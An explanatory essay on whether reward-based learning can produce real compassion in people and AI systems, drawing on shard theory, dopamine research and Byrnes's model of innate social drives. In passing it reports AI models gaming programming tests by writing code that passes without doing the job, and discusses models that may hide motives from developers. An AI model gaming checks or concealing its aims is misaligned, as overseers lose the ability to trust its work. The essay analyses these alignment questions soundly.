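# Can reward instil compassion, or only reinforce compassionate behaviour?

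## The question and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a reward that measures how well things went, and changes so that whatever came before a good result becomes more likely. Psychologists first studied this in animals, computer scientists turned it into algorithms, and companies now use those algorithms to train AI systems. People who work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, disagree about how this kind of learning can affect a learner's motives. Human beings mostly come to care about one another, and reward presumably plays some part in that. But it is not obvious how a reward given in response to events could produce a state of mind like compassion, or whether it only makes compassionate behaviour more frequent without determining the motive behind it.

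### The exchange of July 2022

The question came up in a short exchange in July 2022, after Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, posted a review of other researchers' alignment plans. Soares thought most of the plans missed the main difficulty, which is that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good conduct does not. He cited evolution as a precedent, because it selected people for passing on their genes and they still invented birth control.

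Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, objected in the comments that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly. It shaped a learning process and reward circuitry (the largely inborn brain circuits that determine which events are rewarding), and each person then acquired goals through experience. Pope therefore thought the better comparison for AI was between one person's rewards and that person's values. Somebody who grew up with dogs and showed them affection probably does not want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer, and Pope expected this to hold even if that person became enormously powerful.

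A commenter replied that the dogs prove less than they seem to. Fondness for dogs holds up only because humans already have "environment-invariant compassion in reward circuitry", and AI developers would have to find an equivalent by a search that looks a good deal like evolution. Pope answered that reward circuitry "does not, and cannot implement compassion directly". The discussion around this answer went on to birth control and to whether people's deepest goals change as their abilities grow, and Pope's remark about compassion stood without a rejoinder. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

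1. Reward circuitry cannot implement compassion directly.
2. It can only reward actions that compassion probably drove.
3. People nevertheless become compassionate.
4. So this crude method works, and the problem cannot be that hard.

Few people would dispute the third step as a generalisation, though some individuals show very little compassion. But the second step follows from the first only if rewarding outward actions is the sole alternative to implementing compassion "directly", a term whose meaning is unclear. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who writes about the brain, thinks people also have inborn circuits that reward thoughts and feelings about others, which would be a further alternative. If he is right, human compassion may come from those circuits, and the fact that people are compassionate no longer shows that rewarding actions is enough. A more pessimistic view, common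 among people who worry about AI, is that rewarding only outward behaviour teaches a learner to look good.

### Reward, and what it changes

A reward signal is the number, or in an animal the burst of brain activity, that registers how well things just went. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each event produces. A chess program's rule may simply give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In an animal, the reward circuitry serves as the reward function, and its components are innate drives, such as the one that makes eating rewarding when the animal is hungry. Byrnes treats innate drives the same way in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and includes among them a set of social drives that give rise to compassion, friendship and spite.

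Evolution made brains reward things like food and warmth rather than survival itself because, as Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* points out, an animal can't learn from its own death. These are proxy rewards, which usually, but not always, accompany what matters. Sweetness, for example, was a good sign of nourishment until people learned to make saccharin, which is sweet but not nourishing.

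The learner has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. It often also has a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Experience changes both, while the reward function normally stays the same. A value function is different from a value in the everyday sense, which is a learned, lasting disposition to care about something and act for its sake. For example, a chess program can estimate future reward very accurately without anyone supposing that it cares about chess.

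Suppose that a small child sees a playmate crying and walks over to pat the playmate's arm. Earlier attempts went badly, so the child expects a reward of only 0.2. The playmate smiles, and the smile triggers a reward of 1. The reward prediction error, usually written δ, is the difference between the two:

δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The child's expectation now moves part of the way towards the outcome. The learning rate fixes how far. With a learning rate of 0.1,

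new expectation = 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28

A second smile produces an error of 0.72 and raises the expectation to 0.352. After twenty smiles in a row, the expectation is about 0.90, and the child learns very little from further smiles. If the next attempt brings no smile, the error is −0.90 and the expectation drops to 0.81.

The same error also changes the policy. In a standard family of methods, each adjustable strength in the learner changes by the learning rate, times the error, times a factor for how much raising that strength makes the action more likely (formally, the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability). If the child was as likely to walk over as to stay put, and a single strength determines that probability on the usual logistic scale, the factor is 0.5. The strength then rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, and the probability of walking over next time rises from 50 to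 51 per cent. Real learners have many such strengths, and each changes a little.

That last factor is one solution to the problem of credit assignment, the process by which reward strengthens whatever inside the learner led to it. Credit assignment is part of shard theory, an account of how values form that Pope developed with Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the theory with the example of a person whose reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and the person becomes more likely to have such thoughts in similar situations.

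The phrase "rewarding actions" is ambiguous because what a reward depends on can differ from what it alters. In this example, the reward depended on a friend's face, which is outside the child's head, but the change took place inside it. Pope's claim that circuitry can reward only actions concerns what the reward depends on. On Pope's own theory, reward alters a person's thinking at a deep level. It is still an open question whether a reward that does not depend on motives will strengthen the right ones. The update strengthens whichever motive moved the child across the room, whether concern for the playmate or hope of a teacher's praise, and δ is 0.8 in both cases.

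### How dopamine came into it

The evidence that brains compute something like δ came from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, who in the late 1980s and the 1990s recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or a sound came before the juice, the burst moved to that cue, and the juice itself hardly changed the firing. When the experimenters withheld the expected juice, firing fell below its resting rate at about the moment the juice was due.

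Pleasure would not produce this pattern, since the juice presumably tasted as good as before. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that it matches an error term that computer scientists were already using:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the value function, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For simplicity, this example sets γ to 1 and uses a cue that has come to predict a reward of 0.9. When the cue appears without warning, δ is 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and the neurons fire in a burst. When the juice follows, with a reward of 1, δ is 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is close to zero. If the juice fails to come, δ is −0.9, and the neurons go quiet.

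Later work has complicated this account but not overturned it. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice predict different amounts of reward, so that together they represent a range of possible rewards rather than the single average of the older theory. A group in San Francisco argued in 2022 that dopamine release fits better with a rule that works backwards from a reward to its probable causes. In 2025 a London group described a dopamine signal in one part of the mouse brain that tracks how unexpected a movement is, regardless of its outcome, and so strengthens actions simply because the animal keeps repeating them.

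On the standard reading, a dopamine burst represents reward minus expectation. The important point for compassion is that something else must supply the reward. Juice is rewarding because other, older circuits respond to it, and Pope and Byrnes disagree about what those circuits can respond to.

### What counts as compassion

Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a wish to relieve it for the other's sake. The concern and the wish are standard parts of the definition. The National Academies' workshop report *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) describes compassion as awareness of another's suffering plus a desire to alleviate it. The condition "for the other's sake" is also needed for this question, because without it a man who wants the baby next door to stop crying so that he can sleep would count as compassionate.

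Claus Lamm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, told the workshop that empathy means feeling another's emotional state while keeping clear whose state it is. He said that it is not moral in itself and does not automatically lead people to help. Lamm's team found that a placebo painkiller dulled both people's own pain and their empathy for the pain of others, which suggests that the two share some mechanisms. That would make another person's pain unpleasant to witness. In the self-directed form of this reaction, called personal distress, the witness feels bad and wants the feeling to end, which could happen either by helping or by leaving the room.

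Finally, helping behaviour is visible to an observer, but it can occur without any of these states, or be absent when they are present. Suppose a man collapses on a train. One passenger feels a jolt of the man's fear. Another finds the sight unbearable and changes carriage. A third badly wants him to recover but is stuck behind a crowd and can't help. A fourth fetches the guard because colleagues are watching. A reward for helping would go to the fourth passenger but not the third. Empathy and helping go together on average, according to the National Academies. A proxy reward depends on such a correlation, but a learner could pick up the wrong lesson from the exceptions.

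The fourth passenger wants the man to get help, but only to impress colleagues. The usual way to tell this from wanting something for its own sake is to imagine that it no longer serves the further aim. If the colleagues had got off at the previous station, would the passenger still fetch the guard? In the thread under Soares's post, one participant doubted that dog lovers would generally pass a test of this kind. The participant thought most of them do not want dogs to be happy as a final goal, and under enough pressure would give up that aim for whatever they really wanted.

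How someone acquired a value does not settle why they hold it now. A girl may take up the violin for her parents' praise and, forty years later, play alone because she loves the music. Praise explains why she started, but she no longer plays for it. In the same way, reward might make a person compassionate without making them want the reward, so compassion learned from reward need not be selfish. Whether it is selfish in a given case is a separate, factual question.

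### Three things that "directly" can mean

Pope based the "cannot" claim on Alex Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), an essay published days earlier. Turner argued that people learn concepts such as death or family during life, and that these concepts form in no predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot wire a circuit in advance to detect them. Much of the debate since then has been about what counts as doing this "directly", a word with at least three senses.

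An inborn circuit might contain compassion. Its wiring would then include both some representation of another's suffering and the urge to relieve it, much as wiring in the brainstem contains the blink reflex. Pope's denial is most convincing here, since understanding that someone else is suffering seems to take a lot of learning about other people.

Alternatively, an inborn circuit might detect and reward an inner state that accompanies compassion. The idea of a friend in pain would still be learned. The circuit would only detect some sign that the idea is active, perhaps the bodily arousal that comes with it, and issue reward or its opposite. Byrnes holds a view of this kind, and *Social drives 1* traces several streams of reward to a single "compassion / spite circuit".

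Or a circuit might respond only to what the learner does and what the senses then deliver. Turner readily accepts that such a circuit could include an inborn detector for cute faces, because the detector could connect to cells in the retina whose position the genes fix in advance. An inborn circuit could likewise respond to a smile or the sound of crying.

Once these senses are separated, the 2022 exchange looks less like a direct disagreement. The commenter who placed compassion "in reward circuitry" may equally have meant that the circuits contain compassion or that human circuits produce it under almost any upbringing. Pope could accept the second claim, since outward rewards of the right kind might produce compassion. They would then disagree about how special the right kind is, and so how hard it would be for AI developers to find. Pope denied that circuits contain compassion and then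 said that they reward only actions, without addressing the possibility that they detect an inner state.

Turner's essay does address that possibility, but it rules out only a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and does not fire otherwise. Smoke alarms don't meet that standard. Neither would a circuit that fired fairly often at the thought of a friend in pain and occasionally at other things, though it would still be rewarding an inner state. Turner was also not certain, and first put the chance that evolution had found some way for a circuit to check for thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent, and later revised that to 3. These estimates are low, but they are one person's, and they don't justify saying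 "cannot".

Readers noticed this problem in the comments on *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. One wrote that a method Turner considers roundabout might count as direct specification to someone else, and that it was hard to tell whether they disagreed at all. Another suggested that evolution attaches its goals to signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which older control systems were regulating long before the cortex evolved. This commenter admitted that it was unclear whether to call this direct. Bodily signals are hard to classify because they come from inside the learner, yet they reach the brain much as sights and sounds do, and they change with what a person is thinking.

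A third reader objected that "directly specified" has no definite meaning until someone fixes a code, because with a free choice of code anything can specify anything. This reader proposed treating the brain as a function of genes and environment, b = f(g, e), choosing some property of the brain, h(b), and measuring how much information the genes and the environment each carry about it. This is a clean measure, but of something other than direct specification. Turner does not count the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges as directly specified, since the brain learns them from what it sees. But nearly everyone with normal sight develops them, so differences in upbringing carry little information about who has them. Two people could agree on every fact about these cells and still disagree about whether they are "built in", and the same could happen with compassion.

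Part of the dispute is about facts rather than words. Defenders of Turner's essay agreed, for example, that genes influence how much people seek power, but insisted that the mechanism still matters because AI developers might be able to copy it. One factual question is whether any inborn circuit in the human brain issues reward based on what a person is thinking or feeling about someone else. If one does, Pope's second step is false.

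AI developers also mostly base rewards on outward behaviour. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers have it write answers and score them. The score may come from a person, from another model that imitates people's judgements, or from an automatic test. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reply that comforts a grieving user gets the same score whatever process inside the model produced it. Turner drew the parallel with the genome deliberately. Before training, nobody can say where in a network the concept of a tree will form, so nobody can write a reward that depends on it. Unlike a genome, however, developers can stop partway through training, look for the concept inside the network, and change the reward to suit what they find.

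## The view that reward can only pay for actions, and that this is enough

In essays over the following months, Pope and Turner explained the reasoning behind Pope's brief remark about compassion. They argued that genes can't build a detector for compassion into the brain, yet people given crude rewards for outward events still develop values that extend far beyond those events. Pope thought AI training resembles this process closely enough to make the human example encouraging.

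### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

Turner considered how a company might make an AI system value trees for their own sake. It could write a short program that reads the system's learned model of the world, counts the trees the system believes exist, and gives more reward for a higher count. But the programmer has to write it before training, when the system has no concept of a tree yet, and so can't specify where in the model the program should look.

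The same obstacle applies to genes, because they are fixed before the child learns anything. Turner thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that holds most learned knowledge, probably starts out with largely random connections. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, and the cells that encode a single idea such as death presumably vary much more. Turner also applies the argument to suspecting a scam and sensing that someone has higher status. Another person's suffering is at least as abstract as these.

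Turner had previously assumed that people care about their friends because an inborn circuit detects thoughts of helping them and rewards those thoughts. Such a circuit could still work if concepts form in predictable places. Cells that respond to edges develop in the same area in nearly every sighted person, and the concept of a person might always develop at a fixed position relative to those cells. Turner replied that people blind from birth, whose brains are organised quite differently, would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit produces. This is a good argument against a circuit that checks a location, but a weaker one against a circuit that recognises a concept by its effects, for instance on the heartbeat.

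Behaviour that looks inborn can also have a simpler origin. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, thought that newly hatched chicks peck by instinct. In the 1950s his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced the pecking back to movements the chick makes inside the egg. A reader of Turner's essay gave the example of spiders and snakes, which psychologists used to think people were born fearing. Later research suggested that people have only a tendency to notice such shapes, which makes the fear easy to learn. On the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope made a similar point about babies, whose eyes tend to follow faces. That tendency isn't a reward, but it affects what a baby learns about, and so what it may come to value.

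Turner saw three possibilities. Genes might overcome the obstacle in a way that AI developers could copy, they might overcome it in a way that developers couldn't copy, or they might be unable to access most learned concepts. He favoured the last. If he is right, people come to care about one another without any circuit that detects caring, and AI developers might not need one either.

### How a value forms, according to shard theory

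Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Genes can attach reward to sugar on the tongue because the nerves from the tongue run to a predictable place. At first the baby gets the juice more or less by accident, when it waves an arm and knocks the pouch towards its mouth. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever was active just before, such as the sight of the pouch and the impulse to grab. The next time the pouch is within reach, the baby is more likely to grab it.

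Meanwhile, the baby also learns without reward. Its brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects its errors, and in this way it acquires concepts, including the idea that things still exist when they are out of sight. Once the baby has that idea, a thought about where the pouch might be can lead to juice, and reward strengthens that thought too. The baby starts to crawl around looking for the pouch, and later to plan. Although its genes supplied only a reaction to sugar, it now has a juice shard, a collection of learned influences that steer its decisions towards juice, even in places where it has never drunk any.

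Shards depend on context. On AXRP, Pope discussed a dieter who keeps Oreos out of sight. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an influence that is otherwise inactive, and if another influence, active when the dieter thinks about health, can lead the dieter to prevent that. Someone who had weighed the pleasure of Oreos against fitness once and for all would gain nothing by hiding them.

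In CHAI's example, friendship grows in the same way from a friend's smile. Pope did not give a corresponding example for compassion, but one is easy to construct. Suppose that a three-year-old girl has a baby brother. She finds his crying unpleasant and his laughter pleasant, and genes could have attached reward to both sounds because they reach her brain through the ears. One day he cries because he has dropped his bear. She notices the bear, works out that he wants it, and gives it back, and he laughs. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, including the thoughts that he was upset and that the bear would help, and the decision to fetch it.

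Over several years she has hundreds of such experiences, with different people and different remedies. In each one, someone was unhappy and she did something about it. The thought that someone is unhappy therefore becomes a reliable prompt to help, even when nobody is crying. The idea of a person feeling better may also become rewarding in its own right. Pope compared this kind of learning to a dog trainer making a sound before each treat until the dog finds the sound rewarding too. At fifteen, the girl reads a letter from a friend who is ill. She wants to help, although there is no face or voice to set off the inborn circuits, and although those circuits never detected compassion at any point in her learning.

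The story is plausible, but as with the child who comforted a playmate, it works only if concern was active when the rewards came. She could also have stopped the noise by covering her ears. Pope said only that compassion "probably" drives the rewarded actions. Over a whole childhood, that probability has to be high enough for the rewards to strengthen concern more than competing motives, and the inborn triggers don't guarantee this.

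Shard theory may also rely too heavily on the moment of reward. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It found that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with what is known about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations in which people learned them. For example, a girl who learns that her brother is ill may hear his crying differently from then on, without any new reward.

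### Reward as a cause of values rather than their object

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues, mainly for AI systems, that a learner trained by reward need not want the reward. By this argument, reward could have made the girl kind without being what she really wants. Turner calls a learner a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers the reward without the task to the task without the reward. Someone eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward.

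Turner describes a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "It'll be fun to hang out with my friends" and the thought that the shop is nearby. These thoughts are about friends and the shop, but if the person had been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead. Enough such meals might produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner thinks this can happen but isn't what reward does by default. He compares reward to a chisel that shapes the learner's thinking without becoming the subject of it.

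A sceptic could answer that training selects for whatever earns the most reward, and that a learner that aims for reward will earn the most. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a learner gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who want that above all else.

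This reply is sound, but it also counts against assuming that rewarding compassionate behaviour will produce compassion. If selection doesn't favour a desire for reward over a desire to do the task, it doesn't favour compassion over other motives that produce the same behaviour either. Which motive develops depends on which thoughts the learner already has and how readily reward strengthens each.

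Textbooks also contain proofs that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions that real learners don't meet, such as trying every action in every situation. Someone who never tries cocaine doesn't acquire a taste for it, however rewarding it would have been. If people learned the way the proofs assume, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world.

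Turner has since narrowed the argument. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward simply strengthens existing thoughts, because this isn't true of these algorithms in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added a note saying that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used algorithm PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly after each reward, rather than having the learner predict the results of different plans and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. A learner that chose plans this way could be aiming at reward by design, and Turner agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that does this with unlimited computing power, would seize control of its own reward.

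The restriction matters for human compassion because people imagine the results of their plans. One critic went further and said that the argument applies to neither people nor language models, and that both pursue reward, but that isn't established either. A person can imagine the results of a plan and judge them by whether a friend will recover, without considering reward. But Turner guessed that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, which suggests that they care partly about the experience. He added that he didn't know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, so his guess doesn't show that people want reward in the technical sense.

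### Why Pope looks at individual lives

Pope roughly estimated that evidence from individual human learning should get 66 per cent of the weight in predicting how an AI system's values will relate to its rewards. He gave 4 per cent to evolution and 30 per cent to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and current results in machine learning. He said he had not thought about the numbers very deeply.

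His main reason was that evolution shapes people's values only indirectly, so that once a person's brain and environment are known, the history that produced them adds nothing further. In the notation of probability,

P(values | circuitry, learning process, environment, evolution) = P(values | circuitry, learning process, environment)

The right-hand side has a close counterpart in AI, where a reward function, a training algorithm and training data together produce a system's values. Evolution has no close counterpart there. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope pointed out that the animals of one generation go through billions of steps of learning and then die, losing everything they learned. Only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits carries over to the next generation, whereas AI training keeps what the system has learned from one step to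 the next.

Pope also thought that human lives provide far more data than evolution does. The human species evolved only once, whereas billions of people have each had somewhat different circuitry and experiences, and their values tend to follow from what they found rewarding. He used the example of a person who grew up with dogs to illustrate this. When the commenter objected that the example relies on inborn compassion, Pope replied that a slightly stronger reward for playing with dogs would produce somebody who likes dogs slightly more, not somebody who wants to fill the universe with tiny dog faces. He was claiming only that the relationship between people's rewards and their values is predictable, not that the two match exactly.

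But billions of people aren't billions of independent tests, because they all have much the same reward circuitry. Statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble one another. If a share ρ of the variation in some outcome comes from factors that everyone in the sample has in common, then n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the variation in compassion among all possible reward-trained learners comes from things that all humans share. With ρ = 0.5 and eight billion people, the answer is 2. Even with ρ = 0.05, it is only 20. Pope accepted the general point, and granted that human beings sample a small and restricted part of the possibilities. He replied that evolution is an even narrower sample, which is true, but that is a reason to give evolution little weight and not a reason to be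 confident about AI.

### From "it works in people" to "it can't be that hard"

The commenter objected that AI developers would have to find suitable reward circuitry themselves, whereas every child starts with triggers that evolution adjusted over a very long time. Pope's probability argument doesn't answer this objection. Even if evolution's history adds no information once the circuitry is known, developers don't have the circuitry, and finding it may be the hard part.

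One reply, based on Turner's argument about the genome, is that if genes can't refer to learned concepts, whatever evolution tuned must be fairly simple, so developers should be able to find it. But something simple to describe can still be hard to find. Suppose reward circuitry consists of twenty triggers, each with ten possible strengths. A list of twenty digits describes it completely, but there are 10²⁰ such lists. If one in three leads to compassion, developers will find one almost immediately, but if only one in a trillion does, they will need a very long search or a good idea of where to look.

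The dispute is therefore largely about how sensitive compassion is to the details of the reward circuitry. Pope argued that it can't be very sensitive, since people blind from birth lack visual rewards and still develop human values. But the existence of people with psychopathic traits suggests that some differences matter a great deal. All of this evidence comes from brains close to the human average, so it shows that most small changes do little harm, but not what would happen to a learner with very different rewards.

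Human children grow up in similar circumstances, as well as having similar circuitry. They are weak for years and depend on other people, who can stop playing with a child who hits them. Adults comfort them, explain other people's feelings to them and tell them what kindness is. One writer who agreed with much of shard theory thought that human values come mostly from this long process of social construction, and that people absorb them largely through language. If so, crude rewards "work" in people partly because people grow up in a culture that already values compassion.

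This last point could support Pope's view. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before it receives any reward, so it may absorb much of what a child learns from its culture. Its developers also don't have to rely on triggers as crude as a smile. Pope mentioned that they could train on human judgements, and a person judging a model's answer to a grieving user already knows what kindness looks like. Human compassion evolved, but this doesn't show that all compassion must, since flight evolved in birds and engineers produced it in aeroplanes by design.

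This makes it reasonable to hope that developers can do without evolution's search. But the problem may still be hard, because the human judge, like the smile detector, responds to what the learner does. A participant in the original thread gave the example of a gay man who grows up among hostile neighbours. After a few bad experiences, he presents himself as heterosexual and waits until he can leave. The hostility is wrong, and nobody should wish that it had changed him, but the example shows that reward and punishment can change what someone displays without changing what he wants. Parts of his reward circuitry that the neighbours can't influence continue to support his desires. A model that learned several motives from human writing might likewise keep one that its developers can't see.

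### What Turner and Pope have kept and revised

Turner's estimate of what the genome can access has changed more than any other part of the case. In October 2024 he raised the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events from 3 to 30 per cent because of the discovery of gradient routing, a training technique that makes a neural network store what it learns from chosen data in a chosen region. If the genome did something similar, where a concept would form would be roughly predictable. Turner said it was unclear whether the human genome does this.

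Turner still holds his main claim about reward but has given up one of his arguments for it. In 2022 he saw no more reason to expect an agent to think about reward early in training than to think about any other feature of its situation, such as the colour of the walls. In 2025 he wrote that he hadn't realised how much a language model's training before reinforcement learning changes this. A model that has already read about rewards and graders can think about them from the start, and training on human feedback may strengthen such thoughts. He said experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

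By then, models were cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. One reader who had praised the 2022 essay took this as a real case of reward-seeking. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, replied that such a model is trying to pass the tests, and that it didn't start out wanting reward the way people in the researchers' analogy already want money. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) defends this position. A commenter there wasn't sure the distinction was natural, and another suggested drawing the chain of causes that ends in reward and asking which link the model is aiming at. For a model that comforts people, the chain might run from the user feeling better, to the user sounding better, to a rater's approval, to the score. A compassionate model aims at the user feeling better. Turner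 may be right that few models aim at the score, but a model that aims at the user sounding better or at the rater's approval isn't compassionate either.

Pope still rejects the comparison with evolution, and in a later forum comment he wrote that "Evolution analogies are bad." He also still draws optimism from the idea that simple learning processes can produce complicated values. But on AXRP his optimism was more modest than "the problem can't be that hard". He said that shard theory can't rule out evil, since some people are evil, and that it shows only that this kind of learning can produce real values. He thought developers could probably muddle through. He admitted that most of the theory's successes are explanations of things people already knew.

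He also described ways for genes to access learned concepts, which he had seemed to rule out in 2022. In one experiment, researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope, like Byrnes, explains that the rat's brain contains an inborn signal for salt in the mouth and learns to predict it. The learned prediction links the signal to the rat's concept of the sprayer. When the body runs short of salt, inborn circuits can use that link to make the sprayer attractive.

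Pope thought that inborn circuits might roughly estimate how much anger or awe a person feels from broad patterns of electrical activity in the brain, without locating any particular thought, and attach reward to the result. He also said that parts of the brain assign reward "based entirely on the thoughts", and not on anything an observer could see. This contradicts the claim that the brain can reward only actions. His statement is still consistent with his claim that inborn circuitry can't contain compassion, because he described those parts as learned during life. If an inborn circuit can respond to anger, though, there is no obvious reason why another couldn't respond to some sign of concern for a person in pain.

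## The view that the brain also rewards thoughts about other people

Steven Byrnes has been trying since 2019 to work out what such a circuit might be like. On his account, when a woman comes to believe that her friend is suffering, she immediately gets an unpleasant signal, even if the friend is far away and nothing around the woman has changed.

Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, after the school of psychology that avoided talk of thoughts and feelings. The score in a video game is an example. Byrnes wrote in a forum comment that the reward for eating tasty food is more or less behaviourist too. A non-behaviourist reward depends partly on what happens inside the learner. Some AI researchers have given game-playing programs a reward for curiosity, which is larger when a program fails to predict what appears on the screen.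 Two programs looking at the same screen can then get different rewards, because only one of them predicted it. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes classes the human drives behind social life, morality and self-image as non-behaviourist.

### A part that learns and a part that is inborn

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, and Byrnes roughly estimates that 96 per cent of the brain learns from scratch in this way, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify, including the innate drives. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding,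 and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain.

The steering subsystem has simple senses of its own. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, processes vision separately from the cortex and can detect things like a face or a small scuttling shape. These detectors are crude, so one that evolved because of venomous spiders will also respond to centipedes and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still.

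In support of this division, Asterisk's article on Byrnes cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if a general-purpose learner repeats a few kinds of cell many times, while special-purpose circuits need many kinds. But the finding doesn't show that any of those circuits is involved in compassion.

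Turner and Byrnes have nearly the same picture of the cortex, so they face the same puzzle of how genes could refer to a learned idea. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he admits that the problem may have no solution and that his picture of the cortex may be wrong.

### How an inborn circuit can respond to a learned idea

Byrnes's answer is a small learning device he calls a short-term predictor. It takes input from many cells in the cortex and sends its output along a fixed line to the steering subsystem. Whenever its output differs from an inborn teaching signal, the predictor adjusts its connections to reduce the difference.

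Byrnes illustrates the idea with goslings. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling imprints on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and then follows it. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector fires at anything roughly mother-like, including boots and boxes, and that this trains a predictor on whatever the gosling is looking at. After the critical period, the training stops permanently. The predictor now responds to one particular goose, and its output arrives at a known place, so inborn circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether this is correct, and offers it mainly as practice in using the model.

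Predictors are also an answer to much of Turner's argument about the genome. Suppose that the idea of a spider activates pattern 40,212 in one child's cortex and pattern 771,905 in another's. Both children have an inborn detector for scuttling shapes and a predictor that learns from it. In the first child, pattern 40,212 is usually active when the detector fires, so its connection to the predictor gets stronger, while irrelevant patterns lose their influence. In the second child, the same thing happens to pattern 771,905. The genes specify the detector, the predictor and the output line, but don't have to specify where the idea of a spider will form.

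In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman described a computer model that learned in a similar way. It started with a simple cue, one thing making another thing move, which usually means that a hand is present. The model used this cue to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to work out where people were looking. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) proposed that evolution relies on many shortcuts of this kind. The model shows that a crude cue can train a much better detector, but it doesn't prove that infants learn this way.

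A predictor can only learn an idea that tends to accompany some inborn signal. It may not be able to learn the idea of death, one of Turner's main examples, because no particular sight or sound goes with death in general. Other people are a much better case, since they have faces and voices. A predictor would also make mistakes, so it wouldn't meet Turner's standard of a circuit that fires for one thought and no other, but Byrnes doesn't need one that precise.

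### The spider behind the sofa

Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for the belief that an unseen spider is nearby, which someone might form on hearing that there is one behind the sofa. The only connection between these two dangerous situations is that they involve many of the same ideas. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that the brain must use this similarity before it issues the reward, not only afterwards.

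Suppose the similarity affects only the value function, which learns from reward. Seeing a spider brings a reward of −1, and the warning about the sofa is similar enough to start with a value of −0.6. But the warning itself brings no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value shrinks by a tenth each time, to −0.21 after ten warnings and −0.07 after twenty. The person would soon stop minding spiders they can't see, and would learn to close their eyes when they see one.

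Now suppose a predictor has learned from earlier sightings and outputs 0.6 in response to the warning. This output partly triggers the inborn reaction, including a reward of −0.6. The value function predicted −0.6, so the reward prediction error is zero and the fear lasts. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward.

The predictor also learns from its errors, so if no spider appears when people mention the sofa, it should eventually stop responding. Byrnes offers two reasons why it might not. The steering subsystem sometimes accepts the predictor's output as correct and reacts accordingly, so the output matches the teaching signal and there is no error to learn from. The brain may also reduce the predictor's learning rate to about zero when a person is imagining something rather than looking at it.

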